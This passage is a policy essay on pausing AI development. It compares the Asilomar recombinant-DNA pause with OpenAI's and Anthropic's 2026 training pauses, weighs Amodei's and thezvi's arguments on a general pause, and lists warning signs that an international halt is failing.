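Biologists managed a voluntary pause in 1974. That July, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried about giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and about inserting DNA from cancer-causing viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, about 140 people agreed to let most of the work resume under precautions matched to its danger, and the US National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules in June 1976.

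The Asilomar pause was narrow, and scientists already had a good idea of how to make the work safer, using sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The government could also withhold grants from anyone who ignored its rules. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that most of the scientists in the 1970s had worked in public institutions and could speak freely, which became harder once many worked for companies. AI developers have investors, trillion-dollar valuations and no agreed equivalent of the weakened bacteria. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that experts can stop for several months to solve a defined problem, but it gives little reason to think AI companies could stop for as long as it took to solve alignment.

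AI companies' own pauses have been shorter.

| Developer | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Some training before deployment, and its largest planned run | Two weeks for the training, with the large run on hold until August 28 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training of its most capable models | No date given; until it has further safeguards |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 |

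OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the summer pause to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3, within a week of ending its hold on the large run. Rodriguez notes that since 2025 the company's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. Such a rule makes each company's caution depend on its least careful rival.

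Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety rules, once committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment and no longer promised to pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. When it suggested an industry-wide slowdown in June, the AI researcher Gary Marcus said the company was promoting an option it didn't plan to take, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*.

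Anthropic's November delay is some evidence against Marcus, because it is costly. The company wanted time to protect the new model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and it says no security incident prompted the decision (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied in January. Meanwhile, Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Companies have shown they can stop for weeks, but no major developer has yet persuaded its rivals to stop too.

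### Is a general pause infeasible and undesirable?

Amodei says it is both. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

thezvi replies that the worry about authoritarian states applies to a pause by Anthropic or the United States alone. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If Amodei would, the disagreement is mainly about diplomacy and inspections. If he wouldn't, he has to rely on the benefits and on his confidence in safety. thezvi also sees no explanation of why Anthropic would realise in time that it could no longer build AI safely. The company's withdrawal of its earlier pledge is a reason to doubt that it would keep a promise to stop if keeping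 it meant losing the race.

Amodei and supporters of a general pause disagree less than it sounds, because his pacing principle would itself cause a pause if developers reached a capability threshold before safety had caught up. He would require evidence of a particular danger before stopping, whereas they would stop now and require evidence of safety before resuming. His argument that a pause is infeasible is strong when applied to a long pause by one company, fairly strong for a long pause by one country, and weaker for an agreement with inspections between the United States and China, which neither government has seriously tried to negotiate.

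### Signs that a halt is failing

Officials would need to watch for failure from the first day, because a halt that restrains only honest developers can be worse than none. Some of these signs have innocent explanations, but several together would justify an urgent inspection or a change in the rules:

- Developers can match the best permitted models with less and less computation, but nobody lowers the threshold.
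- Chip factories ship more chips than inspectors can find in registered data centres.
- A data centre uses far more electricity than its declared work requires.
- Existing products keep getting better at hacking or AI research, although no company admits to new training.
- Work under an exemption for safety or repairs takes up a growing share of a developer's computing power.
- Prominent researchers stop publishing, or move to countries outside the agreement.
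- A government delays inspections or declares more and more sites secret.
- The halt keeps being extended, but researchers are no closer to the milestone that would end it.
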